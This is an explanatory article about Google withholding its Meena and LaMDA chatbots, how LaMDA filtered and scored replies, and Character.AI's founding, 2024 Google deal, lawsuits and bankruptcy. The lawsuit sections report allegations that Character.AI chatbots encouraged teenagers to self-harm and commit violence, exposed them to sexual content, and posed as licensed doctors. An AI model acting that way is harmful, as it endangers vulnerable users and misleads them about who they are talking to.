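# Google's decision not to release the Meena and LaMDA chatbots, and the departure of Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas

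## What Google built, what it declined to release, and why two researchers left

Google researchers built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA between about 2018 and 2022, and the company repeatedly declined to release them to the public. Daniel De Freitas, who started the work, and Noam Shazeer, who joined it later, left Google in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, a startup whose users talk with historical, fictional or invented characters. Google rehired both men in 2024 under a licensing deal with the startup. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a similar program, and attracted a very large audience, so people disagreed about whether Google had been prudent or had blundered in holding back its own chatbots.

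A language model is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it on a large body of text, adjusting the parameters until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. The model produces whole sentences by predicting repeatedly, adding each new piece to the text so far. If that text is a conversation, the continuation serves as a reply.

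### From a side project to LaMDA

De Freitas had wanted to build a convincing chatbot since childhood. He told O Popular, a Brazilian newspaper, that he wrote his first one at nine and dropped it because the technology of the late 1990s would not scale. After a degree in computer engineering at the University of São Paulo and four years at Microsoft, he joined Google in 2016 to work on machine learning at YouTube. The main source for what happened next is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. According to the report, he started working on a chatbot as a side project around 2018.

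Google encouraged its engineers to spend a fifth of their time on projects of their own choosing, and the chatbot project, which De Freitas called Meena, began that way. In No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), a podcast interview, Shazeer recalled that De Freitas got few staff, recruited many part-time helpers who neglected their main jobs, and asked colleagues for their allotments of Google's AI chips.

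*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) first described Meena to the public in January 2020. The model had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. It used up to seven earlier turns of a conversation to write the next one. Human raters scored it well above rival chatbots and somewhat below people.

Many later accounts misstate who built Meena, partly because De Freitas, the paper's first author, is listed as Daniel Adiwardana. The show notes of No Priors give his name as Daniel de Freitas Adiwardana. Shazeer is not among the paper's eleven authors. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) thank him twice in the accompanying blog post, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, once for comments on a draft and once for help with the project. He had therefore helped with Meena by January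 2020, but the published record shows no larger role.

Shazeer played a much larger part in LaMDA than in its predecessor, Meena. He was by then a senior figure at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, and had helped invent the Transformer, the 2017 design that most language models are based on. In Shazeer and Wang's *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023), an edited interview for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, he dates his involvement with the chatbot to "2019 or 2020". By his account, he and De Freitas put the chatbot on far bigger models, after which it became a sensation among Google's staff.

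This bigger system was LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that its largest version had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and was trained on 1.56 trillion words of text, nearly forty times as many. Training took almost 58 days on 1,024 of Google's chips. Unlike a plain language model, LaMDA wrote several candidates for each reply, discarded those it scored as unsafe, checked factual claims against outside tools such as a search system, and ranked what was left.

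The LaMDA paper has sixty authors. De Freitas is listed second and Shazeer fourth, each with a note that he did the work while at Google, because both had left by the time it appeared. Only five of the Meena paper's eleven authors are on the list. Press accounts conflict about who led the effort. MediaPost's *Character.AI Co-Founders Return To Google In Licensing Deal* says Shazeer led the team that built LaMDA, while Gulf News says De Freitas led the project and Shazeer was a major contributor. The Gulf News account fits the papers better, though the order of names is weak evidence of who was in charge.

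Sources also disagree on a minor point, who renamed the chatbot. According to the Journal, the team did. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence with Character.ai's Noam Shazeer* (2023), a fuller transcript of the Andreessen Horowitz interview, Shazeer says that Google "forcibly renamed" it and gives only a vague, dismissive reason. The edited version omits the remark. The fuller transcript has obvious errors, such as "20th project" for "20% project", so it is not strong evidence.

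### Degrees of release

Google withheld Meena and LaMDA in the sense that it allowed only the more limited forms of release. A company can publish a paper, which tells outsiders how a system works and how it scored but does not let them talk to it. It can give selected outside researchers access while keeping the system on its own machines and the power to end the arrangement. It can hand over the model files, which contain the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model, and the company cannot take it back. It can build the model into an existing product, where the public uses it indirectly and for limited purposes. Or it can open a public demo that outsiders can use directly. These forms cannot be strictly ranked, since model files may reach fewer people than a demo and still be the more drastic step.

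Google published the Meena paper and put sample conversations online, but it did not release the chatbot. Citing the challenges of safety and bias, Adiwardana and Luong wrote, "we are not currently releasing an external research demo". They said Google was weighing the risks and benefits of releasing the model files and might make them available in the coming months to help other researchers. Adiwardana, also known as Daniel De Freitas, later quit in frustration over the same policy.

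Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, told the Journal that the Meena team had wanted to release the chatbot, even if only in a limited form, but Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. The limited release would have followed the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI gave to researchers while at first withholding it from the public. That put the proposal low on the scale, at about the level of researcher access.

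Starting in 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer looked for ways to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people used each month for things like weather and appointments. The Assistant team ran experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions. *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020*, 9to5Google's summary of the Journal's report, argued that LaMDA suited Assistant better than Google Search because people expect high accuracy from Search and ask a voice helper less critical things. The experiments did not lead to a launch in those years. The two men also asked for a public demo, but executives did not agree to one.

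On 18 May 2021, at Google's annual developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai presented two conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane, as Tech Brew's *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto* (2021) reported the next day. Both were recordings. Researchers had prepared them only days before, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai, according to people the Journal described as briefed on the matter. A staged presentation gives outsiders less information than a paper in one respect, because the company picks the examples and nobody can check the rest. 9to5Google noted that LaMDA was not live in any product that day, though Google named Assistant, Search and its Workspace office software as places where it might be used. In the accompanying blog post, *LaMDA*, Google wrote that it had scrutinised the model at every step and would continue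 to do so as it worked to bring conversation into more of its products. The post did not give a date or offer access.

Outsiders did eventually get to type to LaMDA, in a very restricted way and after De Freitas and Shazeer had gone. At the May 2022 conference Google showed an improved version, LaMDA 2, and an app called AI Test Kitchen through which it would admit people by invitation. The Decoder, reporting on the event, described Google as still holding back on release, and relayed Pichai's statement that thousands of employees had by then tested LaMDA. (Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later dismissed after he called LaMDA sentient, told the Journal that the company had considered releasing a version at that conference and decided against it.)

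Google began rolling out its AI Test Kitchen app to the public on 25 August 2022. Anyone could request access, SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported, but at first Google let in only small groups of users in the United States. Android users got access before iPhone users, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. Google (2022) described three demos when the rollout reached New Zealand that October. One let users name a place and explore it in imagination, and another broke a goal into smaller tasks. The third held an open-ended conversation only about dogs, to test whether LaMDA would stay on the subject when a user tried to change it. Filters blocked words and phrases that broke Google's policies, and users could mark a reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Google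 wrote that these measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

AI Test Kitchen was a public demo in that people outside Google could use it, but it was far from what De Freitas and Shazeer had asked for, because their chatbot was meant to talk about anything.

### The departure, and how far to trust the account of it

By 2021 the two men were taking steps to leave and start a company. The Journal reported that Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise that Google would release it. They left late that year, Shazeer in October, according to MediaPost. In November 2021 they incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI.

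Nearly all of the inside story, including Pichai's request, comes from the one newspaper report, and some parts of it are better supported than others. Nemade is the only named source in the report who explains why leadership turned Meena down. He co-wrote the Meena paper, so he was well placed to know, and his explanation matches the reason De Freitas and Luong gave publicly at the time. But he worked on the chatbot only until 2020, so his explanation may not apply to the later refusals.

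The Journal relies on unnamed people for its account of the push to give outside researchers access, the Assistant experiments, the refusal of a public demo, Shazeer and De Freitas's frustration, and the conversation with Pichai. Readers cannot tell how many sources there were or whether they sided with the researchers at the time. The sources also claim less about motive than later retellings tend to suggest. They say executives rebuffed the two men several times and "in at least one instance" said that the chatbot fell short of company standards for safety and fairness. Their account gives no reasons for the other refusals.

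Google's spokesman broadly confirmed this account, saying that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred it from wider release for "various reasons" over the years. He called the work interesting but said that a research prototype is a long way from a reliable product that people can safely use every day, and that Google has to take more care over releases than a small startup does. Google's refusal is therefore about as well established as it can be without documents. Its reasons on each occasion are less certain, since the Journal quotes no memo or review from the time.

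De Freitas and Shazeer both declined to speak to the Journal, but Shazeer discussed the chatbot elsewhere. In a video interview that appeared in January 2023, which the Journal quotes, he said that it had caused "a bit of a stir" inside Google and that the two of them eventually decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Asked on No Priors that April why Google had not released it, Shazeer, who had pressed the company to launch, replied that "large companies have concerns around launching products that can say anything". He guessed that Google had weighed the potential losses against the potential gains. By September he was blunter, telling Wang that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun".

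Shazeer speaks of reputation, while Nemade speaks of safety and fairness. Both explanations can be true, but Shazeer had an interest in giving his. He was by then chief executive of Character.AI, whose selling point was that it launched quickly, and he was talking to two of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz and Elad Gil, a host of No Priors.

He also wanted a launch because it could help justify spending on larger models. He told Wang that the largest improvements in language models would come from scale, from spending a billion or a trillion dollars on a model instead of a million. He thought nobody would spend that much without first seeing an enormously valuable application, and that dialogue could be one. By this reasoning, each time Google refused to launch a chatbot, it also delayed the money for the next model.

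## Google's reasons: safety, accuracy and reputation

Accounts of why Google held back Meena and LaMDA usually combine four worries: that a chatbot might produce harmful or prejudiced replies, that it might state falsehoods, that either fault might damage Google's reputation, and that a bad launch might hurt the search advertising that earns most of the company's money. The worries are connected, since an offensive reply is also embarrassing, but the evidence is good for the worry about harmful replies and thin for the one about advertising.

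### Harmful and biased replies

Google gave this reason in the January 2020 blog post that introduced Meena. Nemade's later account, which is based on the company's AI Principles, agrees with it.

Google adopted those principles after employees protested against Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract for software that would pick out potential drone targets such as cars. Google dropped the project and in 2018 promised not to use its AI in weapons. According to the Journal report that Fox Business carried, Pichai also announced seven principles for the company's AI work, among them that AI tools should be accountable to people and "built and tested for safety". These principles were too general to define how many bad replies were too many, so someone at Google still had to decide.

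The Meena paper is little help in judging that decision, because its main score measured only how sensible and specific the chatbot's replies were. Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowd workers, people paid for small online tasks, whether each reply made sense in the conversation and, if so, whether it was specific to that conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as an answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks equally well. The score is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

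The researchers needed the second question because a very dull program can do well on the first. To show this they built one that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible and none of them specific, so it scored 35%. Meena scored 79% in free conversation and people scored 86%. (People lost most of their marks for vagueness: 97% of what they wrote made sense, but only 75% was specific.)

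Neither question covers safety. An insult could earn full marks if it made sense and closely fitted the person it was aimed at. Meena scored 79% while a separate classifier screened out candidate replies that might be sensitive or toxic, and the researchers gave testers no incentive to provoke it. Either a fairly safe chatbot or a very unsafe one could have got that score under those conditions. The public evidence about the 2020 refusal is therefore what the researchers and Nemade said about it, with no safety measurement to support their statements.

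### How LaMDA chose a reply

Google published such a measurement for LaMDA two years later. Thoppilan and colleagues took two aims from the AI Principles, avoiding harm and avoiding unfair bias, and turned them into rules for the chatbot's replies. The rules prohibit slurs, explicit sexual content, harmful misinformation, and medical or investment advice. Replies also must not encourage self-harm or violence, promote alcohol or gambling, or take sides for or against a political party. The paper's "unsafe" label therefore covers investment tips as well as incitement to violence.

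Crowd workers then held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some talked normally, some raised sensitive subjects, and some tried to make the model break the rules. Other workers rated each reply against the rules. The researchers used these ratings for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen or labelled examples. This taught LaMDA to predict the ratings a reply would get, so the same model could both write replies and rate them.

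When a user types something, LaMDA first generates several candidate replies. For each candidate it estimates the probability that raters would find it safe, and it drops any candidate below a set threshold. It ranks the rest by this sum:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that raters would apply that label. "Interesting" was a new label, for replies likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity. The model then checks the claims in its draft by sending a query to a set of tools (a search system, a calculator and a translator). After reading the result, it either sends another query or writes a final version for the user.

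Suppose a user mentions that they are visiting the Eiffel Tower tomorrow. The table illustrates the choice. Its figures and the safety threshold of 0.90 are invented.

| Candidate reply | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Climb up the outside after dark, the guards never look." | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.20 |
| "Lovely! Did you know it opened in 1899?" | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
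| "That's nice." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The dare has the highest sum, but LaMDA would drop it before ranking because 0.30 is below the threshold. The second reply then ranks above the third, 4.00 to 3.00, but it has the wrong date, which neither the filtering nor the ranking would catch. At the last stage, the model looks up the tower's opening, gets back 1889, and corrects the sentence.

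LaMDA rejects any reply that it scores below the safety threshold, however witty the reply is. But this filter depends on the accuracy of the model's own estimate. If LaMDA had given the dare a safety score of 0.93, the user would have received it.

### What the safety test measured

To test the method, Thoppilan and colleagues held back 1,458 turns from the conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. Each version of the model replied to these turns, and three raters checked every reply. A reply passed if, for each rule, at least two raters said the reply did not break it. The safety score is the share of replies that passed.

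Fine-tuning raised the largest model's score from 88.0% to 95.2%, reducing the number of unsafe replies from about 175 to about 70. Without fine-tuning, a model with 2 billion parameters scored 84.8%, only about three points less than the largest model, which was nearly seventy times bigger. Fine-tuning raised the small model's score to 93.8%. Larger models improved the chatbot's conversation, but Google could not have expected size alone to eliminate unsafe replies.

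The remaining 4.8% is LaMDA's failure rate when testers tried to provoke it, and only for the kinds of provocation they thought of. The rate at which ordinary users would have met unsafe replies also depends on how often they provoke the chatbot and how often it fails when they don't. Suppose, again inventing figures, that 2% of messages were provocative and that LaMDA failed on 0.1% of the others. The overall rate would be 0.02 × 4.8% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.19%, roughly one reply in 500. At a million replies a day, that would still be some 1,900 unsafe replies daily. A company of Google's size had to think about the number of unsafe replies, which can be large even when the rate is small.

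The real rate could also have been worse than the measured one. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that most testers found common problems and missed rare ones, and they wanted future testing to reward people for finding unusual but severe failures. Their score also counts all violations equally, whether a slur or a stock tip. They wrote the rules for American society, and people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowd workers.

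The method had two other limits, both involving harms that scoring individual replies would miss. People might not realise that they were talking to a machine, or might know it and still attribute a personality to it, and either mistake would make them easier to deceive or manipulate. The method also did not measure slow effects, such as users coming to depend on the chatbot. Thoppilan and colleagues described their work as a recipe that might eventually lead to production-ready versions.

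The paper appeared in January 2022, after the refusals. It is good evidence that LaMDA had a safety problem, which fine-tuning reduced but did not remove. It does not show what results were available to executives in 2020 or 2021, or whether they looked at any.

### False statements

The same paper reports worse figures for the second fault. It measures groundedness, which is the share of replies making claims about the outside world whose claims a known source supports. On a test of 784 replies, the largest model scored 57.9% before fine-tuning and 73.2% after learning to use the search tool. Even then, more than a quarter of the replies that made factual claims contained some that raters could not trace to a source. Groundedness is an imperfect measure of accuracy, since some of those claims may have been true and a source can be wrong, but a low score is a reasonable warning sign.

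Two of the paper's examples show how this worked in practice. When asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the model drafted a reply that named her as an influence on the painter Joan Miró. Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, but Gascoigne didn't have her first solo exhibitions until the early 1970s. The search stage found no support for the claim, and the model replaced it with a sourced remark about her training in Japanese flower arrangement. In the other example, LaMDA correctly told a user that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, but when asked a few turns later what he had collected in space, it answered that he had brought back moon rocks.

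The accuracy problem was real, but it is harder to establish whether it was a reason for the refusals. Nemade spoke of safety and fairness, and the Meena post mentioned factuality only as something to work on later. The best evidence from the period is indirect. When Google showed LaMDA in May 2021, it stressed its efforts to improve the chatbot's accuracy, and Fox Business lists internal arguments over accuracy and bias among the reasons for the company's caution.

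Pichai was more explicit in October 2025. He said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later than OpenAI did, but that its chatbot had not reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". NDTV quotes him as adding that it still had many issues. He did not specify them, and "okay with Google" is as much about the company's standing as about the chatbot's errors.

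It is also hard to treat inaccuracy as decisive, because it did not stop Google from opening its own chatbot, Bard, in 2023. In an interview that April, quoted by Murray (2023), Pichai said that no one in the field had yet solved hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up false but plausible statements. Bard, which drew partly on LaMDA's technology, was already open by then. Google had told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. If inaccuracy did stop Google in 2021, it was because executives then saw less to gain by accepting false statements.

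### Google's name

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, supported Shazeer's account of "brand risk", though he had less reason to describe it that way. He told a Stanford audience in December 2025 that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin (2025) presents this as a mistake, which makes it more believable than an excuse would be. He was describing the years after Google published the Transformer design, not a specific decision about Meena or LaMDA. He also gave a second explanation, that Google had not taken the technology seriously enough and had invested too little in computing for it.

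James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, defended the slow pace in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release. He told a conference that the technologies carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). His remark is too broad to support one of the four reasons over another.

Unnamed current and former Google employees told the Journal that years of controversy had made executives wary of how public AI demos might affect Google's reputation. The Journal's report mentions three episodes, some more relevant to the refusals than others.

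In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into offensive replies, including support for Adolf Hitler. Some Google employees had Tay in mind when they worried about Meena. The comparison was apt in one respect, because Tay failed through deliberate provocation and the Meena researchers' published tests did not look for that. Tay's withdrawal also came early enough that it could have influenced all of Google's decisions.

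The second episode happened at Google. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher there, said in late 2020 that the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of large language models and then complaining about it in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said that the research was not rigorous enough. Launching LaMDA publicly would have meant releasing the kind of program her paper was about, while people were still arguing over whether Google listened to such criticism. In May 2021, a week before Pichai presented the LaMDA recordings, the company promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. The dispute may have influenced decisions about LaMDA, but it came too late to explain why Google withheld Meena in January 2020.

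The third concerned Blake Lemoine, the engineer who called LaMDA sentient. He told the Washington Post that it resembled a child of seven or eight "that happens to know physics", and he published transcripts of his conversations with it. Google fired him in the summer of 2022 for breaking its confidentiality policy, according to Bove (2023), in *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient*. Google said that his concerns had no merit and that his disclosures broke its employment and data-security rules. Bove agrees on the science, writing that such language models predict words and do not feel emotions. Still, Lemoine had done something close to what Thoppilan and colleagues had warned of in January 2022, even though he was an employee who knew he was talking to a program.

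Lemoine also says that Google dropped the idea of releasing LaMDA at its May 2022 conference because his conclusions had begun causing controversy inside the company. Nobody else in the Fox Business report confirms this, and his account gives him the central role. But he had no obvious interest in making Google look timid, since in 2023 he was arguing that such chatbots were still experimental and dangerous to release. Even if he is right, De Freitas and Shazeer had left months before, so the controversy can explain only Google's later caution, such as the narrow demos in AI Test Kitchen.

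### The search-advertising business

The claim that Google was protecting its advertising comes from the same unnamed employees, who said executives feared for the search business as well as the company's reputation. Search advertising supplied most of the nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The motive is plausible, but no named executive cites it in any of these accounts, and neither Nemade nor Shazeer does.

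It is also unclear what the fear was. It may have been that a chatbot's blunders would make people trust Google Search less, which would be a worry about reputation and the money Google could lose if it suffered. Or it may have been that a good chatbot would answer questions directly, so people would see fewer pages of results and fewer advertisements. De Freitas and Shazeer did tell colleagues that chatbots would revolutionise how people searched. But the Fox Business report mentions the risks of public demos, which fits the first explanation better.

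Google's conduct is weak evidence for the same conclusion. From 2020, its Assistant team was trying LaMDA on users' questions. Elizabeth Reid, the vice president in charge of search, said the company had been demonstrating search products with generated answers internally since early 2022. Google would be unlikely to have run those projects if it had been determined to keep chatbots out of search, though it could have run them without being in a hurry to launch. By February 2023, Google executives were openly discussing a related commercial problem: answers assembled from other people's websites could deprive those sites of visitors. They wanted to include links to the sources to avoid upsetting the owners. This shows that executives considered the effect on the search business once a launch was close, but not that the same concern had kept LaMDA from the public two years earlier.

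## Character.AI and Google's 2024 licensing deal

Character.AI opened a test version of its website to the public on 16 September 2022, about two and a half months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Visitors could chat with an imitation of Queen Elizabeth or of Draco Malfoy from the Harry Potter books, or create their own character. They did this by writing a description in the character's voice, a greeting and, optionally, some sample dialogue. The language model continued from this text, so it replied in character. Users could also rate replies from one to four stars, which mainly affected how that character spoke later.

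Character.AI was quite different from the assistant that De Freitas and Shazeer had wanted Google to ship. LaMDA in Google Assistant would have given people practical help in Google's own voice, while Character.AI offered many characters, mostly written by its users, for role play and company. This format made false statements less harmful, because a wrong date from a fictional character matters less than one from a Google product. It did not reduce the risk that users would come to depend on a chatbot, which the LaMDA paper had listed among the harms its tests did not measure.

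The founders wanted to build more than entertainment. Goldman (2024), in *Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders is the latest sign*, quotes a 2022 blog post in which the company imagined a personal AI "always available to help you with anything". In 2023, Shazeer told Forbes that the startup's new models would bring it closer to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do important tasks at least as well as a person. Character.AI therefore trained its own language models, which is expensive.

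Character.AI started with $43 million from investors. In March 2023 a group led by Andreessen Horowitz added $150 million and valued the company at $1 billion, although Goldman notes that it had no revenue. That May, the company began selling a $9.99 monthly subscription, and its phone app drew more than 1.7 million downloads in a week. The site had 3.5 million daily visitors by January 2024.

Few of these people paid. According to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, the service had 20 million monthly users in February 2025 and was earning about $30 million a year some months later, mostly from subscriptions. That is roughly $1.50 per user per year. Even if all the revenue came from subscriptions, about 250,000 subscribers, or a little over 1% of users, would have been enough to produce it.

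In September 2023 Character.AI was reportedly in talks to raise capital at a valuation above $5 billion, with Google rumoured to be the investor, but Goldman reports that the round never happened. Meta launched rival AI characters the next month.

### The deal of August 2024

Google and Character.AI announced their agreement on 2 August 2024. Google received a non-exclusive licence to the startup's existing language models, so Character.AI could still use them and license them to others. Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their researchers went to Google. According to press reports, about 30 of the startup's roughly 130 employees moved. Dominic Perella, Character.AI's general counsel, became interim chief executive.

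Investors received a reported $88 a share. That was about two and a half times the price in the March 2023 round, when the whole company was valued at $1 billion. If the number of shares had not changed much, the new price valued the company at about 2.5 × $1 billion, or $2.5 billion, the figure that most early reports gave. (By the same ratio, a share had cost about $35 in 2023.)

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had paid $2.7 billion, and later accounts generally use that number. The $2.5 billion figure is a value placed on the shares. Character.AI said the agreement would also provide money for its continued growth, which might account for the difference. Neither company announced a price, so both figures depend on reporting.

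Shazeer became very rich from the deal. The New York Times reported that he owned 30% to 40% of Character.AI, a stake worth $750 million to $1 billion at a $2.5 billion valuation. The Wall Street Journal reported that people at Google widely regarded his return as the main reason the company had paid so much. Google described the deal as a licence and said it was welcoming back former colleagues.

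Soon after the deal, Character.AI largely stopped building large language models, the most ambitious part of its founders' plan. Perella told the Financial Times that it did so because Google, OpenAI and Amazon had far more money to spend, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*. (The $4 billion is in Australian dollars.) The company would concentrate on its consumer app, which was popular mostly with people aged 13 to 25.

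### How the deal differed from an acquisition

In a licensing-and-hiring deal, a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders. Unlike the buyer in an acquisition, it does not take control of the startup by purchasing its shares or business. The startup keeps its product and name and remains responsible for its debts and any lawsuits.

The difference matters to competition authorities because US law requires companies to notify the government of most large purchases of shares or assets and wait for a review before completing them. A non-exclusive licence combined with job offers does not normally count as one, even if the company gets the people and technology it wanted.

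Goldman compared Google's agreement with two others from the same year, in which Microsoft hired much of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and Amazon hired Adept's team. PYMNTS counted at least six such deals between early 2024 and the summer of 2025, which often left the remaining startup struggling to survive. In July 2025, Google paid $2.4 billion in another licensing deal that brought it the top executives of Windsurf, a coding startup.

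Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the US Justice Department was examining whether the Character.AI agreement broke antitrust law and whether Google had structured it to avoid a formal merger review. The inquiry was at an early stage. Google said that it was happy to answer regulators' questions, that it held no ownership stake in Character.AI and that Character.AI remained a separate company. No outcome has been publicly reported.

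### Safety and the lawsuits

Goldman recounts that well before the deal, critics faulted Character.AI for letting users build chatbots based on Adolf Hitler and Saddam Hussein. After the company tightened its filters, they questioned whether teenagers should befriend chatbots or use them as therapists.

Huang and Martineau (2025), in The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning on Safety*, report that some employees had similar worries before the deal about how the products affected children. They also saw messages from September 2024 in which Perella attributed a slowdown in user growth partly to the start of the school year. The company's leaders evidently knew that many users were of school or college age, whatever ages those users had entered when they signed up.

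Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the company had designed the product to keep users engaged, given children no proper safeguards and failed to warn parents of the danger. Character.AI said it was heartbroken by the death and took its users' safety very seriously. It announced new protections at the same time, including a notice that directs users to a suicide-prevention line when they type certain phrases.

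Garcia also sued Shazeer, De Freitas and Google. Google had not made the app, so her lawyers offered two main theories connecting it to the harm. The first was that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Under product-liability law, a company that supplies a part can be liable if it took a substantial role in building that part into a defective product, and Garcia alleged that Google had done this with its language-model technology. The second was that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI's wrongdoing, for example by supplying computing services. To show that Google knew, the complaint cited concerns inside the company about LaMDA before the founders left, the same concerns that had led Google to withhold the chatbot.

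Google answered that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not created, designed or managed any part of the app.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead, including both theories against Google. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also ruled that the app could count as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

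These rulings were on a motion to dismiss, for which a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Conway did not find that the chatbot had caused the death or that Google had contributed to it. Google said it strongly disagreed with the decision. Character.AI said it would continue to defend itself and pointed to the safety features it had added.

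Two other families, both in Texas, sued in December 2024, alleging that the chatbots had exposed their children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm and violence. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation that month into how Character.AI treated minors. The same month, the company introduced a separate model for users under 18, with stricter limits on sex and violence. It also added a reminder after an hour of continuous use and clearer notices that the characters are not real people. In September 2025 the parents of a 13-year-old Colorado girl who had died by suicide filed a similar suit.

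In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and the related lawsuits by other families, without disclosing the terms. The settlement ended the cases before a jury decided whether the product was defective or whether Google shared responsibility, so Conway's order is the furthest a court went on either question in Garcia's case.

### From the ban on teenagers to bankruptcy

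By then, Character.AI had stopped offering its main product, open-ended conversations with chatbots, to users under 18. It announced the change in October 2025, to take effect on 25 November, and said these users could still read old chats and make videos and images. The company cited questions from regulators and parents about how teenagers should use the technology.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had ordered seven companies that September, including Character.AI and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions. The agency issued the orders for a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

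Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it had endangered children and violated consumer-protection law. An unredacted filing that October added allegations that chatbots had encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting. Pennsylvania sued the company in May 2026 over characters that presented themselves as licensed doctors, including psychiatrists. No court has found the allegations in either case to be true.

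On 18 September 2026, Character.AI announced in *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026) that its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, was leaving to become Disney's chief technology officer. The company expected some of its technical staff to join him. On 12 October it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

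Character.AI's bankruptcy filings give as much weight to costs as to the safety failures. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that lists the company's high costs first, then potential litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, legal costs contributed but the business would have been unsustainable without them. A company in bankruptcy has some reason to play down its own misconduct, but the small share of users who paid makes this explanation believable.

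Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general asked the court to consider child safety and privacy in any sale. In their notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they alleged that the company marketed the service as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) counts 39 states and the District of Columbia in the coalition, and argues that the judge should pause the sale because the company might have built its models from data it had no right to collect. In early November, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the judge was set to overrule the states' objections to the auction rules.

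The auction had two winning bidders. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims. Character.AI says that it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18 to the new owner. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026.

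The winning bids total a little over $52 million, about 2% of what Google reportedly paid in 2024. This is weak evidence about whether Google overpaid, because Google was paying largely for people who had left the startup long before the bidding. Disney's arrangement looks much like Google's on a smaller scale. Business Insider reported in October that Disney was paying $60 million to hire 66 of the startup's employees, three times its bid for the licence and claims.

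### The founders since 2024

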